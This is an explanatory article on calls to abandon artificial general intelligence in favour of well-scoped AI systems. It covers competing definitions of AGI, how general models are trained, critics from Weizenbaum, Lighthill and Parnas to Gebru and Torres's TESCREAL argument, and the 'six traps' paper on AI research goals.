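# Calls to Abandon AGI in Favor of Well-Scoped AI Systems

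## AGI, narrow AI and what the critics ask for

Several of the largest AI companies say they are trying to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), a hoped-for system that would match or exceed people at most cognitive tasks. A scattered group of researchers and campaigners thinks they should give up the project. These critics want developers to build systems for stated tasks and users, and to write down in advance what inputs a system will get and the conditions it will run under, so that someone can test it against that description before anyone relies on it. Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist, and Émile Torres, a philosopher, ended their paper on AGI by urging researchers toward "well-defined and well-scoped systems", in the words of the Montreal AI Ethics Institute's summary. Software that transcribes dictation for one hospital's radiologists could meet that description, unlike a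 chatbot meant for everyone and any task.

Narrow AI is built for one task or a small family of tasks. The term describes what a system can do, whereas "well-scoped" describes what its makers have committed to and checked. A face-recognition program is narrow, but it is not well-scoped if its vendor sells it to any police force for use with any camera in any light. A general model restricted to a single job is harder to classify, because it still has its other abilities.

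### What counts as AGI

Mark Gubrud first used the phrase "artificial general intelligence" in a 1997 paper. Shane Legg, now at Google DeepMind, coined it independently in 2001 for a book by Ben Goertzel, according to *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026). The number of definitions has grown since then.

OpenAI's 2018 charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Blili-Hamelin, Hancox-Li and Smart (2024) point out in *Unsocial Intelligence* that this labor-market standard treats every other kind of work as less valuable. At Google DeepMind, Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2023) instead use percentiles of human performance in *Position: Levels of AGI*. A system reaches "Competent AGI", the level closest to what most earlier writers meant by AGI, when it does at least as well as the median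 skilled adult on most cognitive tasks. It doesn't have to perform physical tasks or be deployed.

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) uses a well-educated adult as its standard and borrows its tests from human psychometrics. It scores ten abilities out of ten points each, and a total of 100 means AGI. François Chollet, the researcher behind the ARC-AGI puzzle benchmarks, defines intelligence as how efficiently a system picks up skill on tasks that are new to it, and he rejects performance on familiar tasks as the measure.

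Whether GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, counts as AGI depends on the definition. Blaise Agüera y Arcas and Peter Norvig argued that year that GPT-4 and its rivals already were AGI, since they could discuss a wide range of topics and perform a wide range of tasks in several languages. Morris and colleagues replied that breadth without reliability is not enough, and put the leading language models of September 2023 on the first of their five levels, "Emerging AGI", which is roughly the level of an unskilled person. Hendrycks and colleagues later gave GPT-4 a score of 27 out of 100. GPT-4 plainly falls short of the definition in OpenAI's own charter, which Morris and colleagues match to their fourth level. For Chollet, the school and bar exams that GPT-4 passed would be weak evidence, because they measure skill it already had.

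Aguilera Briones (2026), in *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, made this comparison more systematically, using the claim that current generative systems are AGI because they outdo a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks. The claim held only under a definition based on task performance. It did not hold under the psychometric, skill-acquisition and levels-based definitions, and it could not be settled under the economic one without evidence that the systems replace labor. One person chose the definitions and did all the scoring, on sources from 2024 and 2025, so the results are more useful as an illustration than as a measurement. Still, more evidence about what the systems can do seems unlikely to resolve the disagreement, because the definitions use different criteria, and people who announce that AGI has arrived may agree on all the facts with people who deny it.

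Superintelligence means a system that would far exceed people across most cognitive tasks. The line between it and AGI is also unclear. In *Keep the Future Human*, the physicist Anthony Aguirre (2025) reserves "full" AGI for a system that performs essentially all human cognitive tasks at or above the level of top experts, which no single human does, and uses "superintelligence" for systems beyond that. Morris and colleagues call a system superintelligent once it outperforms every human at a wide range of tasks, so their superintelligence is close to Aguirre's "full" AGI. The bills that would ban superintelligence use their own wording.

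### Breadth, skill and autonomy

Much of the trouble comes from using one word for several properties. Aguirre separates them by rereading the initials as autonomy (how far a system acts without human direction), generality (the breadth of tasks it can handle) and intelligence (its skill at them). Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025) grade breadth and autonomy from 0 to 5 in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, while Morris and colleagues grade skill against skilled adults. Together the two schemes place four familiar kinds of system roughly as follows.

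| System | Breadth | Skill | Autonomy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess engine (Stockfish) | One game (grade 1) | Superhuman | Picks every move, while people start and end the game (grade 3) |
| Protein-structure predictor (AlphaFold) | One task (grade 1) | Superhuman | Returns a structure when a scientist supplies a sequence (grade 1) |
| Chatbot (ChatGPT-3.5) | Many kinds of task (grade 3) | Near an unskilled person on most tasks, competent at short essays and simple code | Answers on request, and people check the output (grade 2) |
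| Coding agent (Claude 3.5 Sonnet with tools) | Many kinds of task (grade 3) | About average human level, sometimes better | Carries out long sequences of actions (grade 3) |

Some of these placements call for caution. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel graded neither Stockfish nor AlphaFold. The chess engine's grades are based on those they gave AlphaGo, the Go-playing program, and AlphaFold's are based on the wording of their scale. They graded Claude 3.5 Sonnet as a general model with tools, the design that coding agents use, but its skill rating comes from Aguirre. Both models are also old, and coding agents in particular have improved considerably since.

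Oddly, Kasirzadeh and Gabriel give the game-playing program AlphaGo the same autonomy grade as the language model Claude when it has tools. They score the effects of a system's actions separately, under "efficacy", where AlphaGo, whose moves affect only the board, gets 1 and Claude with tools gets 3. A system can also be highly autonomous at a fairly narrow task. The most autonomous system they profile, a Waymo self-driving car, gets grade 4 for autonomy but only grade 2 for breadth.

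Morris and colleagues use a different scale of autonomy. They place the use of AI for protein folding, as with AlphaFold, near the top, at "AI as an Expert", because the system does the central intellectual work. Yet AlphaFold takes no action in the world and starts nothing by itself. Their scale measures how much of the thinking people hand over, while the other measures how little people supervise the system, so a critic who objects to "autonomous AI" could mean either.

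Breadth is also ambiguous. Morris and colleagues classify systems as either narrow or general, while Kasirzadeh and Gabriel object that breadth comes in degrees. *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a compendium of criteria for such systems, also records this dispute. In *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research*, Blili-Hamelin, Graziul and colleagues (2025) count eight notions of generality in machine learning, including being able to do many tasks and being trainable for any task. The method used to build a chess program may be general in the second sense even though the finished program only plays chess.

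"Tool" and "agent" refer to positions on the autonomy scale. Tool AI answers or assists under human direction and does not pursue goals on its own. An agent plans and takes actions over many steps with little human direction. The same model can serve as either, depending on the software around it. Morris and colleagues stress that greater capability allows more autonomy but does not require it. Developers can build a very skilled, very broad system and still keep a person in charge of each step.

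### How a general model is made

Nearly all modern AI consists of neural networks, which are very large sets of numbers ("weights") that turn an input into an output. Aguirre explains how developers train them with the example of an image classifier. The network takes in a photograph and gives a probability for each possible label. The training program scores the network on how much probability it gave the right label, adjusts the weights in the direction that raises the score, and repeats this a huge number of times. The trained network can only label photographs, so a developer who wants it to do another task has to train again. Aguirre thinks engineers could probably use this procedure to build a system that outperforms people at nearly any discrete, well-defined task a person can do. If so, the critics' alternative would cover a wide range of tasks, though not those that nobody knows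 how to score.

Developers make a general model with the same procedure but a different score. In the first stage, pretraining, the network works through a large fraction of all the good-quality text ever written, along with images and sound, cut into small units called tokens. At each point it assigns probabilities to the possible next tokens, and its score rises with the probability it gave the actual one. Doing this well requires many skills, because the text contains the results of almost every kind of written work. A network must learn some translation to reliably predict the English version that follows a French sentence, some algebra to predict the solution that follows a problem, and some programming to predict the code that follows a programmer's comment. Some people have nonetheless called language models narrow, because predicting the next token is the entire task.

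So the breadth comes from the data and the score, and nobody at the company adds the tasks one at a time. According to Aguirre, GPT-4 developed many abilities that its trainers neither predicted nor intended. A chess program may play a move its developers didn't expect, but it will not start giving medical advice. The developers of a general model have to discover some of what it can do. Because they never list its abilities, developers who wanted the breadth without one particular ability would have to filter the training data beforehand or suppress the ability afterwards.

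Training takes an enormous amount of arithmetic. Engineers count it in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single additions or multiplications, and estimates put GPT-4's training at about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Aguirre compares a total of that order to everyone on Earth doing one calculation every five seconds for around a billion years. Scaling, which means using more computation, data and weights, improves the training score quite predictably, but it is much harder to predict which new abilities will come with the better score.

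Pretraining yields a text predictor, and further training turns it into an assistant. People rate the model's answers, and reinforcement learning adjusts its weights to make highly rated answers more likely. Because people rate answers across many kinds of work, this stage tends to preserve the model's breadth of ability and even add to it. Since 2024, developers have also trained models to write out long chains of reasoning before answering, which has improved their performance in mathematics, science and programming.

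The last step is connecting the model to tools. Software around the model, often called scaffolding, lets it search the web, edit files or run programs, and passes the results back to it. In a coding agent, for example, the model proposes a change to some code, the software makes the change and runs the tests, and the model reads the errors and tries again, in a loop. Developers now retrain models to do this well, so tool use is partly built into the model itself. Even so, most of the autonomy is added late in the process, where a company could leave it out, whereas the model's breadth is there from the start.

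In late 2026, general systems can write and debug software, work through problems in mathematics and science, interpret images and speech, and operate other programs, but their abilities are hard to measure. Burnell and colleagues, writing in March 2026, describe systems that act on their surroundings through tools and may call on other AI systems. They describe these systems' abilities as still "jagged" and judge existing benchmarks insufficient for a reliable profile, with large gaps for learning, attention, social cognition and a system's monitoring of its own thinking. In October 2025, Hendrycks and colleagues attempted a full profile and gave GPT-5 a score of 57 out of 100. It received full marks in mathematics and in reading and writing, and none for storing new long-term memories. Companies have since released stronger models, so the score reflects the state of AI in 2025.

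### What "abandon" could mean

General systems are already in wide use, so the call to "abandon AGI" is ambiguous. It can mean not building AGI in the first place. If AGI means Aguirre's full AGI, of which he could name no example in 2025, companies would drop a plan and users would lose nothing. It can also mean stopping at today's level, so that people keep their chatbots and coding agents but nobody trains anything more capable. Someone would then have to define today's level. Or it can mean withdrawing existing systems, which would take a good deal away from current users. This last reading follows if Agüera y Arcas and Norvig were right in 2023 that AGI already existed, or if the objection is to any system whose uses nobody has stated.

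The main critics do not all ask for the same thing. Aguirre wants to prevent AGI and superintelligence, which he calls closing the gates, but his version of tool AI would allow general-purpose models of roughly average human ability under guaranteed control. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues ask researchers to replace AGI as the field's guiding goal with many specific ones, which would not require withdrawing any existing system. Gebru and Torres trace the pursuit of AGI to seven movements they label TESCREAL, and their work is the basis for *The TESCREAL Bundle*, a page from DAIR, the research institute Gebru founded. Their phrase "well-scoped", read strictly, would rule out an all-purpose chatbot. The AI Now Institute, a policy research group that studies corporate power over AI, published its criticism as *The AGI Mythology*. Margaret Mitchell, who co-wrote the paper with Blili-Hamelin, has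 also argued with other colleagues against building fully autonomous agents, which would limit how independently a system acts but not how many kinds of task it can do.

OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI are on the other side of the debate. Aguirre writes that all four began with the specific goal of developing AGI. Legislators joined the debate more recently, and by early December 2026 members of the US Congress and the UK Parliament had introduced bills to ban superintelligence.

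## Weizenbaum and the critics of the 1970s and 1980s

Critics developed many of the arguments against general AI long before anyone had such a system to sell. Between the mid-1960s and the mid-1980s they made three claims that are easy to confuse: that machines could not do what researchers promised, that nobody could trust them to do it, and that some tasks should stay with people even if a machine could do them well. Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at MIT, came to the third claim, the moral one, through a program he had written.

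### ELIZA and the tasks to withhold

*ELIZA* (Weizenbaum, 1966) describes a program of the same name that holds typed conversations in English. The program looks for keywords in the user's sentence, picks the highest-ranked one and tries its templates. Given "It seems that you hate me", a template finds "you" and "me", drops the opening words and puts whatever is between the two into a stock reply: "What makes you think I hate you". If the program finds no keyword, it makes an empty remark or returns to something the user typed earlier. Weizenbaum had it imitate a psychotherapist because a therapist can appear to know nothing without seeming odd. A patient who mentions a long boat ride and hears "Tell me about boats" assumes that the therapist has a reason for asking. Users could assume the same of ELIZA, so any understanding in the conversation came from them.

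Weizenbaum wrote his paper on ELIZA to make the program look ordinary, but people were still impressed. *Joseph Weizenbaum*, a University of St Andrews page, lists the reactions that shocked him: people wanted to talk to ELIZA in private, therapists suggested automated therapy, and some believed the program had solved language understanding. The psychiatrist Kenneth Colby and his colleagues wrote in 1966 that a computer might handle several hundred patients an hour.

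Ten years later, in *Computer Power and Human Reason*, Weizenbaum separated deciding from choosing. Deciding means calculating which option best serves a given aim, which a computer can do. Choosing also involves settling on the aim, which takes judgment that he thought people acquire by living a human life. Since nobody knew how to make computers wise, he concluded, "we ought not now to give computers tasks that demand wisdom". He described two kinds of project that he said researchers should refuse. The first replaces a person with a machine in work that depends on respect, understanding or love, such as therapy. The second meets no pressing need and has irreversible side effects that nobody can fully foresee, and his example was speech recognition.

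In *A Response to John McCarthy*, Weizenbaum (1976) repeated from his book that he saw no way to put a bound on the intelligence a computer could in principle attain. But he argued that a computer's experience of the world must differ from a person's, which would leave its intelligence "alien" to some human affairs. He would have refused to build even a narrow, well-scoped program that only conducted therapy and had been thoroughly tested for that purpose. His objection to speech recognition also makes it hard to claim him as a forerunner of the case for well-scoped AI, because very well-scoped products such as hospital dictation software rely on that technology.

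Weizenbaum distrusted the habit of turning moral objections into technical ones. *Computer Power and Human Reason*, a University of St Andrews page, gives his story of scientists who wanted to stop the carpet bombing of Vietnam but thought moral opposition was not enough, so they proposed the widespread use of landmines as an alternative.

### McCarthy's answer

John McCarthy, who gave artificial intelligence its name and ran Stanford's AI laboratory, called Weizenbaum's book "moralistic and incoherent". He argued that computers shouldn't do a task if nobody should do it, but that it was unclear what could be wrong with giving a machine work that people rightly do. He saw no objection to machine therapy that cured people, and thought the public should weigh the costs and benefits of such programs once they existed. He also rejected Weizenbaum's use of the word "obscene" for some research.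 In *Reply to Weizenbaum's Reply and Challenge to a Debate*, McCarthy (1976) asked how a graduate student could be sure of not being guilty of obscenity. He also offered to debate whether computer psychiatry would be immoral if researchers tested it for efficacy and side effects, as is customary in medicine.

McCarthy's reply to the moral claim exposed a weakness in it, since Weizenbaum had given no clear rule for deciding which tasks to withhold from computers. McCarthy also answered the technical claim. He noted that people who are deaf and blind come to see the world much as others do, so unusual experience need not prevent a computer from understanding people.

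McCarthy's reply was weakest on therapy. Weizenbaum feared that patients would come to regard themselves as mere objects, and that machine therapy would spread an image of humanity "prohibitively costly to human culture". McCarthy's own method could take these harms into account. But a medical trial measures patients' outcomes, so it could record a cure while missing a change in how everyone else thinks about people. McCarthy did not address this. He answered that there was no candidate program he would support and that work on one was premature, which only postponed the question. Weizenbaum, however, had no evidence that the harm would occur.

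Two other Stanford scientists were kinder to the book. The geneticist Joshua Lederberg, in *Review of Joseph Weizenbaum's Computer Power and Human Reason*, described it as a mosaic of "well-reasoned analysis and passionate pleading". The computer scientist Bruce Buchanan (1976), in a review with the same title, thought even readers who knew computers could benefit from its challenge to sharpen their moral criteria. Both men had helped create DENDRAL, a program that infers a chemical compound's structure from mass-spectrometer readings. Another critic, with a quite different complaint, liked to use DENDRAL as an example.

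### Lighthill on general-purpose programs

Britain's Science Research Council asked James Lighthill, an applied mathematician from outside AI, for an independent view of the field. *Artificial Intelligence* (Lighthill, 1972), which the council published the next year, divided the research into three categories. Category A, advanced automation, aimed to replace people at specific tasks. Category C used computers to model the brain and nervous system. Category B, "building robots", was supposed to connect the other two through machines that mimicked human abilities, such as hand-eye coordination or common-sense problem solving, but did no useful job. Lighthill found respectable if disappointing progress in automation and brain modeling, but he thought robot building had gone so badly that he doubted AI was a single field.

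Lighthill blamed the combinatorial explosion. A program that searches by trying combinations of the facts it holds soon has too many to try. Ten items can be arranged in about 3.6 million orders, and twenty in more than two quintillion. Programs avoided this problem only when programmers built in a great deal of human knowledge about one subject, as they did with DENDRAL. Lighthill therefore judged the results "to some extent encouraging" for highly specialized programs and "wholly discouraging" for general-purpose ones. According to the encyclopedia article *Lighthill report*, he expected category B to be abandoned within 25 years, while automation became ordinary engineering and brain modeling joined psychology and neurobiology. Of all the early critics, he comes closest to saying researchers should drop the general ambition and keep the specific systems, although his reason was simply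 that the general work was failing.

Lighthill also pointed to an automatic landing system for aircraft, built with conventional control engineering, which the British regulator had certified after demanding convincing evidence of a failure rate below one in ten million. McCarthy replied in *Review of "Artificial Intelligence"* that this system relied on radio signals to fix the plane's position and a straight runway guaranteed to be clear. He argued that landing on an unprepared dirt strip, with potholes and perhaps cows, would take AI. Both were describing the system's operating envelope, the stated conditions under which it was designed and tested to work. The landing system could meet the regulator's strict standard because its envelope was narrow, and McCarthy was interested in the conditions outside it.

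His larger complaint was that Lighthill's categories left out the study of intelligence itself, independent of any application or brain. But he conceded that researchers kept inventing general schemes of intelligent behavior and promising too much for them, though he wrote that one would most likely prove adequate in the end.

### Rules, skill and commitment

Lighthill reported that general programs had failed, and the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus tried to explain why they were bound to fail. In *What Computers Can't Do* (1972), he argued that AI researchers assumed people act intelligently by following rules, perhaps without knowing it. But a person who needed a second rule to apply the first would need a third to apply the second, so Dreyfus concluded that at some point people just see what the situation calls for. He also argued that giving a program more facts wouldn't solve the problem.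 Someone betting on a horse usually considers its age, past races and jockey, but the deciding fact may be that the horse is allergic to goldenrod or that the jockey has just quarreled with the owner. Nobody can list in advance everything that might matter, and a program that checked every fact it had would never finish.

Dreyfus and his brother Stuart later described how people gain a skill. Beginners follow rules, such as changing gear at a given speed, but as they become experts they stop using them and respond to the whole situation. The brothers concluded that programs built from experts' stated rules would not get beyond competent performance, because the experts no longer used the rules they reported.

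Dreyfus was right that explicit rules were the wrong approach to AI, but he was wrong, or at least far too confident, about the limits of machines. Neural networks learn to translate and converse from examples instead of written rules, and their success gives some support to his view. He also thought that human intelligence depended on having a body and human needs, but language models have become skilled at a wide range of work with neither. In the 1992 edition of his book, he accepted that his argument about rules did not apply to neural networks, but he doubted that they would generalize as people do.

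Terry Winograd wrote one of the most admired AI programs of the early 1970s, which followed typed instructions to move simulated blocks. By 1986, when he published *Understanding Computers and Cognition* with Fernando Flores, a former Chilean minister, he had given up on that kind of work. The book draws on Martin Heidegger's philosophy and on the theory of speech acts, which treats talking as a way of doing things such as promising. Winograd and Flores argued that to use language is to take on commitments, and that a computer cannot do this because it cannot be responsible for anything. Because their claim is about responsibility rather than ability, no performance by a machine could refute it. Chatbots can now type promises fluently, but in 2024 a Canadian tribunal held Air Canada liable for what its chatbot had told a customer about fares, and rejected the airline's suggestion that the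 chatbot was responsible for its own actions.

Winograd and Flores wanted designers to build tools that help people coordinate. In this kind of coordination, one person makes a request, and another promises to meet it, declines or makes a counteroffer. Someone who makes a promise later reports that the work is done, and the person who asked says whether it is satisfactory. Flores's company sold an email program, The Coordinator, that had users label their messages as requests, promises and so on, and kept track of open promises. It did not need to understand the messages. The anthropologist Lucy Suchman later objected that such labels discipline the people who have to use them, so a modest tool could still give managers more control over staff.

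### Military AI and missile defense

Weizenbaum had complained that the Pentagon's research agency, which sponsored speech-recognition research, saw that work as a long step toward a fully automated battlefield. In 1983 the same agency, by then called DARPA, announced the Strategic Computing program, a plan to spend about $600 million over five years on AI and fast computers. The agency promised a self-driving land vehicle, an automated assistant for fighter pilots and a system to help naval commanders manage battles.

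In 1984, Computer Professionals for Social Responsibility (CPSR), a group that grew out of discussions at Xerox's research center in Palo Alto, published a critique by Severo Ornstein, Brian Cantwell Smith and Suchman. They argued that every computer system, including AI systems, can act wrongly in situations its designers did not anticipate. War produces such situations constantly. They also worried that automation would lead to more automation, because faster weapons leave people less time to think, which becomes the reason to hand over more decisions. Their argument did not depend on AI failing most of the time, since one wrong response in a nuclear crisis could be disastrous.

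David Parnas, a software engineer who had long advised the US Navy, made a more detailed argument about missile defense. In June 1985 he resigned from a panel advising on computing for the Strategic Defense Initiative, President Reagan's planned shield against nuclear missiles, and explained why in eight short papers. Engineers can test a bridge at several loads and infer how it will behave at the loads in between, but they cannot do this with software, because one changed digit can send a program down a different path and a large program has far more possible states than anyone can test. Programmers make software dependable largely by using it and repairing what goes wrong. Parnas argued that this would be impossible for the shield, because its designers could not know what decoys an enemy would use or which of its own sensors and computers would survive, nobody could test the whole system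 under realistic conditions, and the war would be over before anyone could fix a fault.

Parnas did not expect AI to make the project work. He wrote that rule-based AI programs were developed by trial and error and that their behavior was hard to predict. He did not think mathematical proofs of correctness would help either, since a proof only shows that a program meets its specification, and nobody could write a reliable specification for an unknown attack.

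The panel Parnas had left, known as the Eastport Group, concluded that the software was feasible if designers split the shield into loosely coordinated parts, so that one failure would not bring down the rest. Supporters added that even an imperfect shield would help to deter an attack. These replies partly answer the claim that the software would be useless. They are weaker against Parnas's claim that nobody would have grounds to trust it. Reagan's proposal to make nuclear weapons "impotent and obsolete" would have meant relying on the shield completely.

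### What later systems have overtaken

The critics' claims that machines could not do particular tasks have held up worst. Lighthill thought the recognition of handwriting "completely out of reach" and considered the large sums spent on recognizing ordinary speech wasted. Computers now do both routinely, and they also translate. In chess, McCarthy lost a £250 bet that a program would improve enough by 1978, and the machine that beat the world champion in 1997, IBM's Deep Blue, fit Lighthill's account well, since engineers had built it for chess and filled it with expert knowledge. AlphaZero did not fit his account, because Google DeepMind gave it only the rules in 2017 and it learned chess by playing against itself. Today's language models go further by acquiring knowledge of many subjects in a single training process. Lighthill's report was right that no such general system would appear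 in the 20th century, but he treated the failure of the methods he surveyed as evidence against the goal itself.

Better systems have weakened the arguments about trust much less. A more capable model might write missile-defense software with fewer mistakes, but it would still be impossible to rehearse a nuclear attack realistically. Parnas's reasoning applies only where testers cannot reproduce the conditions of use and users cannot repair faults in time, which excludes most software. The present dispute over safety testing is partly about whether his reasoning also applies to a general model, for which nobody has listed the conditions of use.

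Weizenbaum's moral claim does not depend on what machines can do. Capable machines make it more pressing in one way, because people are tempted to delegate more to a program that performs well, but they also make it harder to uphold. ELIZA could not treat anyone, so refusing to use it as a therapist did patients no harm. If a program did relieve depression in people who had no other care, withholding it would leave them ill, and Weizenbaum's defenders would need better evidence of the harm to human culture than he ever gave.

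## The AI-ethics case against AGI as a goal

Gebru and Torres published their paper against AGI in the journal *First Monday* in April 2024. In part of it, they argue that engineers can't properly test a system when nobody has said what it is for, which resembles Parnas's argument about missile defense. The rest covers the people who want AGI and where their ideas came from, and critics have mostly focused on that part. In February 2025, Blili-Hamelin and fifteen co-authors argued separately against AGI as a research goal, without relying on that history.

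### Gebru and Torres's argument

Reduced to its steps, the argument runs roughly as follows.

1. AGI has no agreed definition, and nobody has stated which tasks such a system would do.
2. Engineers cannot properly test a system for safety if nobody has stated its tasks.
3. Companies pursue AGI anyway, largely because of an ideology common among the people who lead and fund them.
4. That ideology carries discriminatory attitudes, and the pursuit of AGI harms marginalized groups and concentrates power.
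5. Researchers should therefore work on defined tasks, for which they can develop safety protocols.

The recommendation follows from the points about definition and testing alone, if one accepts that people shouldn't build what they can't test. The points about ideology explain why the project continues and give another reason to oppose it.

Gebru and Torres support the claim about definitions by quoting people who want to build AGI. Globaia's *A field guide to the ideologies behind the AGI race*, an illustrated guide to their paper, lists some of these definitions alongside the one in OpenAI's charter. Cassio Pennachin and Ben Goertzel, who edited the first book on AGI, described a program with "its own thoughts, worries, feelings". Peter Voss, who says he helped coin the term, required only the cognitive abilities of a smart, well-educated person. The textbook authors Stuart Russell and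 Peter Norvig described a universal algorithm for learning and acting in any environment.

Critics call AGI "undefined" both because people disagree about what it means and because nobody has specified what the system is for. Hendrycks and colleagues' scoring scheme would settle the disagreement about meaning if everyone adopted it. But a model that scored 100 out of 100 would still lack the list of users, inputs and conditions that a safety tester needs, so better definitions of AGI don't resolve the argument about testing.

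One of the paper's examples is Galactica, a language model for science that Meta released in November 2022. Meta advertised that it could summarize academic papers, solve math problems "and more". Users soon got it to write authoritative-sounding nonsense on subjects such as crushed glass, and Meta pulled the public demo after three days. Because Meta's description was so open-ended, it is hard to say which answers counted as failures. But users found the faults within days just by trying the model, so Meta could have found them first. The problem seems to be at least as much that Meta skipped testing as that the model was impossible to test.

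### The ideology and its history

The first of the seven TESCREAL movements is transhumanism, whose followers want to use technology to enhance people until they are more than human. Extropianism was its first organized form. Singularitarians expect machine intelligence to improve itself beyond human understanding. Cosmists hope to spread minds through space and re-engineer the universe. Rationalists aim to reason better. Effective altruists try to do the most good using evidence and calculation, and longtermists give great moral weight to the far future.

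Transhumanism is the link between eugenics and AGI. Francis Galton coined the word "eugenics" in 1883 for the project of improving the human stock by having "fit" people breed more and others less. In 1957 the biologist Julian Huxley used the word "transhumanism" for the idea that humanity could transcend itself, and in 1959 he became president of the British Eugenics Society. From the late 1980s a new generation of transhumanists hoped that technologies such as genetic engineering would achieve within one lifetime what Galton had expected to take many. Gebru and Torres call this a second wave of eugenics, according to the Montreal AI Ethics Institute's summary. Some people in these circles then helped start work on AGI. Goertzel wrote of "transhuman AGI", and DeepMind's founders approached the investor Peter Thiel for money after the 2010 Singularity Summit.

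Gebru and Torres say the old prejudices came along with the ideas. In their conversation published by Truthdig as *What's Behind the Race to Create Artificial General Intelligence?*, Torres says leading longtermists have approvingly cited Charles Murray, known for his claims about race and IQ. Globaia quotes Carla Cremer, a former effective altruist, describing an internal metric that subtracted points from candidates with an IQ of 100 and added points only for IQs above 120. These examples are ugly, but they don't show how common such views are among people who build AI.

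The claim about concentrated power has support that doesn't depend on what founders think about IQ. The chief technology officer of a startup that translates Ethiopian languages reported that it lost potential investors because they believed OpenAI and Meta had made it obsolete. Yet the big companies' models performed poorly in those languages. A company that claims to do everything can evidently draw investment away from one that does a single thing better.

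### One ideology or several

Ozy Brennan, in *The “TESCREAL” Bungle*, grants that the label describes something real. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who wants an indefinite pause because he expects AGI to wipe out humanity, and the investor Marc Andreessen, who thinks delay costs lives, both assume that human minds are nothing special and that AI will strongly influence the future. Brennan compares them to Republicans and Democrats, who notice only their disagreements, while a medieval peasant would notice how much they agree on, such as choosing leaders by vote.

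Brennan objects that Torres assumes everyone in a conversation believes its premises. An effective altruist can worry about AI without accepting transhumanism, and many people who work on AI have never heard of any of the seven movements. Brennan mostly responds to Torres's essays and does not address the argument about testing.

The claim that the ideology drives the race is hard to square with Yudkowsky, whom Gebru and Torres count as a leading member and who wants the race to stop. Torres answers in the Truthdig conversation that "accelerationists" and "doomers" want the same techno-utopian future and differ mainly over how likely AGI is to kill everyone. That may well be true, but then the shared vision doesn't determine whether someone tries to build AGI now, which depends largely on how dangerous they think it is. The claim is also in some tension with the paper's starting point, that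 the builders of AGI can't agree on what it is. If they can't, they may not all want it for the same reason.

Gebru and Torres accept that many people who work toward AGI do not hold these views. Their narrower claim concerns those who set the goals and provide the money, among whom the overlap is considerable. Torres's example is the philosopher Nick Bostrom, a transhumanist who took part in the Extropian movement, worked closely with Goertzel and helped found longtermism. Torres has also said that effective altruists who work only on poverty or animal welfare don't count as TESCREALists.

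This version is easier to defend, though it explains the start of the race better than its continuation. Early backers of DeepMind included Thiel, Elon Musk and Jaan Tallinn, all of whom Gebru and Torres place within the bundle. Microsoft's investment in OpenAI grew to a reported $10 billion in 2023, the year after ChatGPT's release, and hope of profit is enough to explain it. *TESCREAL*, a later reference entry by Torres, summarizes the 2024 paper as arguing that the race "emerged out of" a single movement, which is fairly plausible as a claim about how the race began.

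### Whether the origin matters

Another objection is that an idea's origin does not settle its merit. The blog post *Against TESCREALISM* imagines someone who attacks democracy by grouping it with fascism and communism under "Demotism", an ideology of rule by the people. Anyone can discredit anything this way, the post argues, by choosing a group with enough bad members. It also rejects the claim that eugenics passes down from one movement to the next, and asks whether readers should discount everything by the philosopher John Rawls because, it says, he supported eugenics.

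This is generally right, since AGI could be a good idea even if eugenicists had thought of it first. But Gebru and Torres also claim that racism, ableism and similar attitudes remain widespread in the movement to build AGI. If people who control a powerful technology hold such attitudes now, it hardly matters where they got them. Gebru and Torres could also reply that history can count against a belief when it shows that people never had good reasons for holding it. If AI researchers simply inherited AGI as an unquestioned goal, its defenders still owe everyone else an argument for it. They may have a good one, in which case the history no longer counts against the goal.

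Neither reply connects the attitudes to the products. Gebru's best-known earlier study, written with Joy Buolamwini in 2018, found that commercial programs for classifying faces by gender made far more mistakes on darker-skinned women than on lighter-skinned men. Those programs were narrow, so a product can discriminate even if its makers have no plan to build AGI. Their well-defined task made the fault easy to measure but did not prevent it.

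Without the history, the points about definition and testing still support working on defined tasks, as do the harms that Gebru and Torres attribute to very large models, such as environmental damage. But the case loses an explanation of why AGI became the goal, and with it a reason to distrust the people in charge. The main objection to general systems would also then no longer apply if someone worked out how to test them well enough. Even without such a method, a company could train a general model and release it only for the jobs it had managed to test, a much weaker restriction than abandoning AGI.

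### Six traps for AI research

Blili-Hamelin and colleagues cite Gebru and Torres, but their own argument is about how researchers choose goals. They describe six obstacles to choosing good goals, which they call "traps", and argue that talk of AGI makes each one worse, though they don't claim it created them.

They call the first trap the illusion of consensus, in which people use the same word and assume they want the same thing. OpenAI's charter defines AGI by what work a system can do. Yet in December 2024 journalists reported that OpenAI and Microsoft had agreed to consider AGI achieved once OpenAI's systems could generate at least $100 billion in profits. An official who heard that OpenAI was close to AGI could easily picture a machine scientist and not realize that the term might refer to a profit target. The authors do not object to contested terms as such. Researchers still argue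 about what "privacy" and "fairness" mean, and those arguments are useful because everyone knows they are happening.

The authors also argue that vague goals make bad science easier, or "supercharge" it. In one of their examples, researchers cited a model's ability to link specific objects to a more general visual context as evidence of "imagination", without showing that their measurement captured what people mean by the word. The authors describe a subtler problem, in which a team tries many things, finds an improvement, and then writes it up as though it had set out to test a hypothesis. If the hypothesis is that a system is a step toward AGI, almost any improvement will seem to confirm it.

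The trap of presuming value-neutrality is treating a choice about values as a technical matter. One of the paper's examples is "universal intelligence", a measure that Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter proposed in 2007. It adds up the reward an agent would earn in every environment that a computer could simulate, giving each environment a weight that halves with every extra bit in the shortest program that describes it. Success in very simple environments therefore counts for far more than success in anything as complicated as a hospital ward, even though the formula looks neutral because it includes no human purpose. Legg and Hutter had reasons for that weighting, but a nurse might reasonably want a different one.

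"Stop Treating 'AGI' as the North-Star Goal of AI Research" uses the term "goal lottery" for cases where luck or incentives lead a field to adopt goals that have little merit. One example is benchmarks, the standard tests on which companies compete. A top score brings money and reputation even when it predicts little about how a model performs in use. The paper extends this concern to Chollet's ARC puzzles, which he meant as a corrective, because companies now compete on those too. Its historical example is the long neglect of deep learning, the method behind today's neural networks, while industry invested in rule-based expert systems. Deep learning recovered in the 2010s partly because suitable chips happened to be available.

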